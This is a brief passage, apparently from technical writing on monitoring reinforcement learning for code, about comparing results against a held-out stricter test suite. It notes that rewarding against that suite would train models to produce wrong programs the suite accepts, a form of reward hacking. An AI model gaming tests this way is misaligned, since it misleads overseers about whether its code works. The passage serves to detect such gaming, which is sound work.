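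The comparison should cover the same problems each time, or weight them the same way, because a batch with more hard problems would look like drift. It also requires a reference that does not determine the reward. If a team starts using the stricter suite to assign reward, training rewards the wrong programs that suite accepts, and later audits need new tests or human review to detect them.
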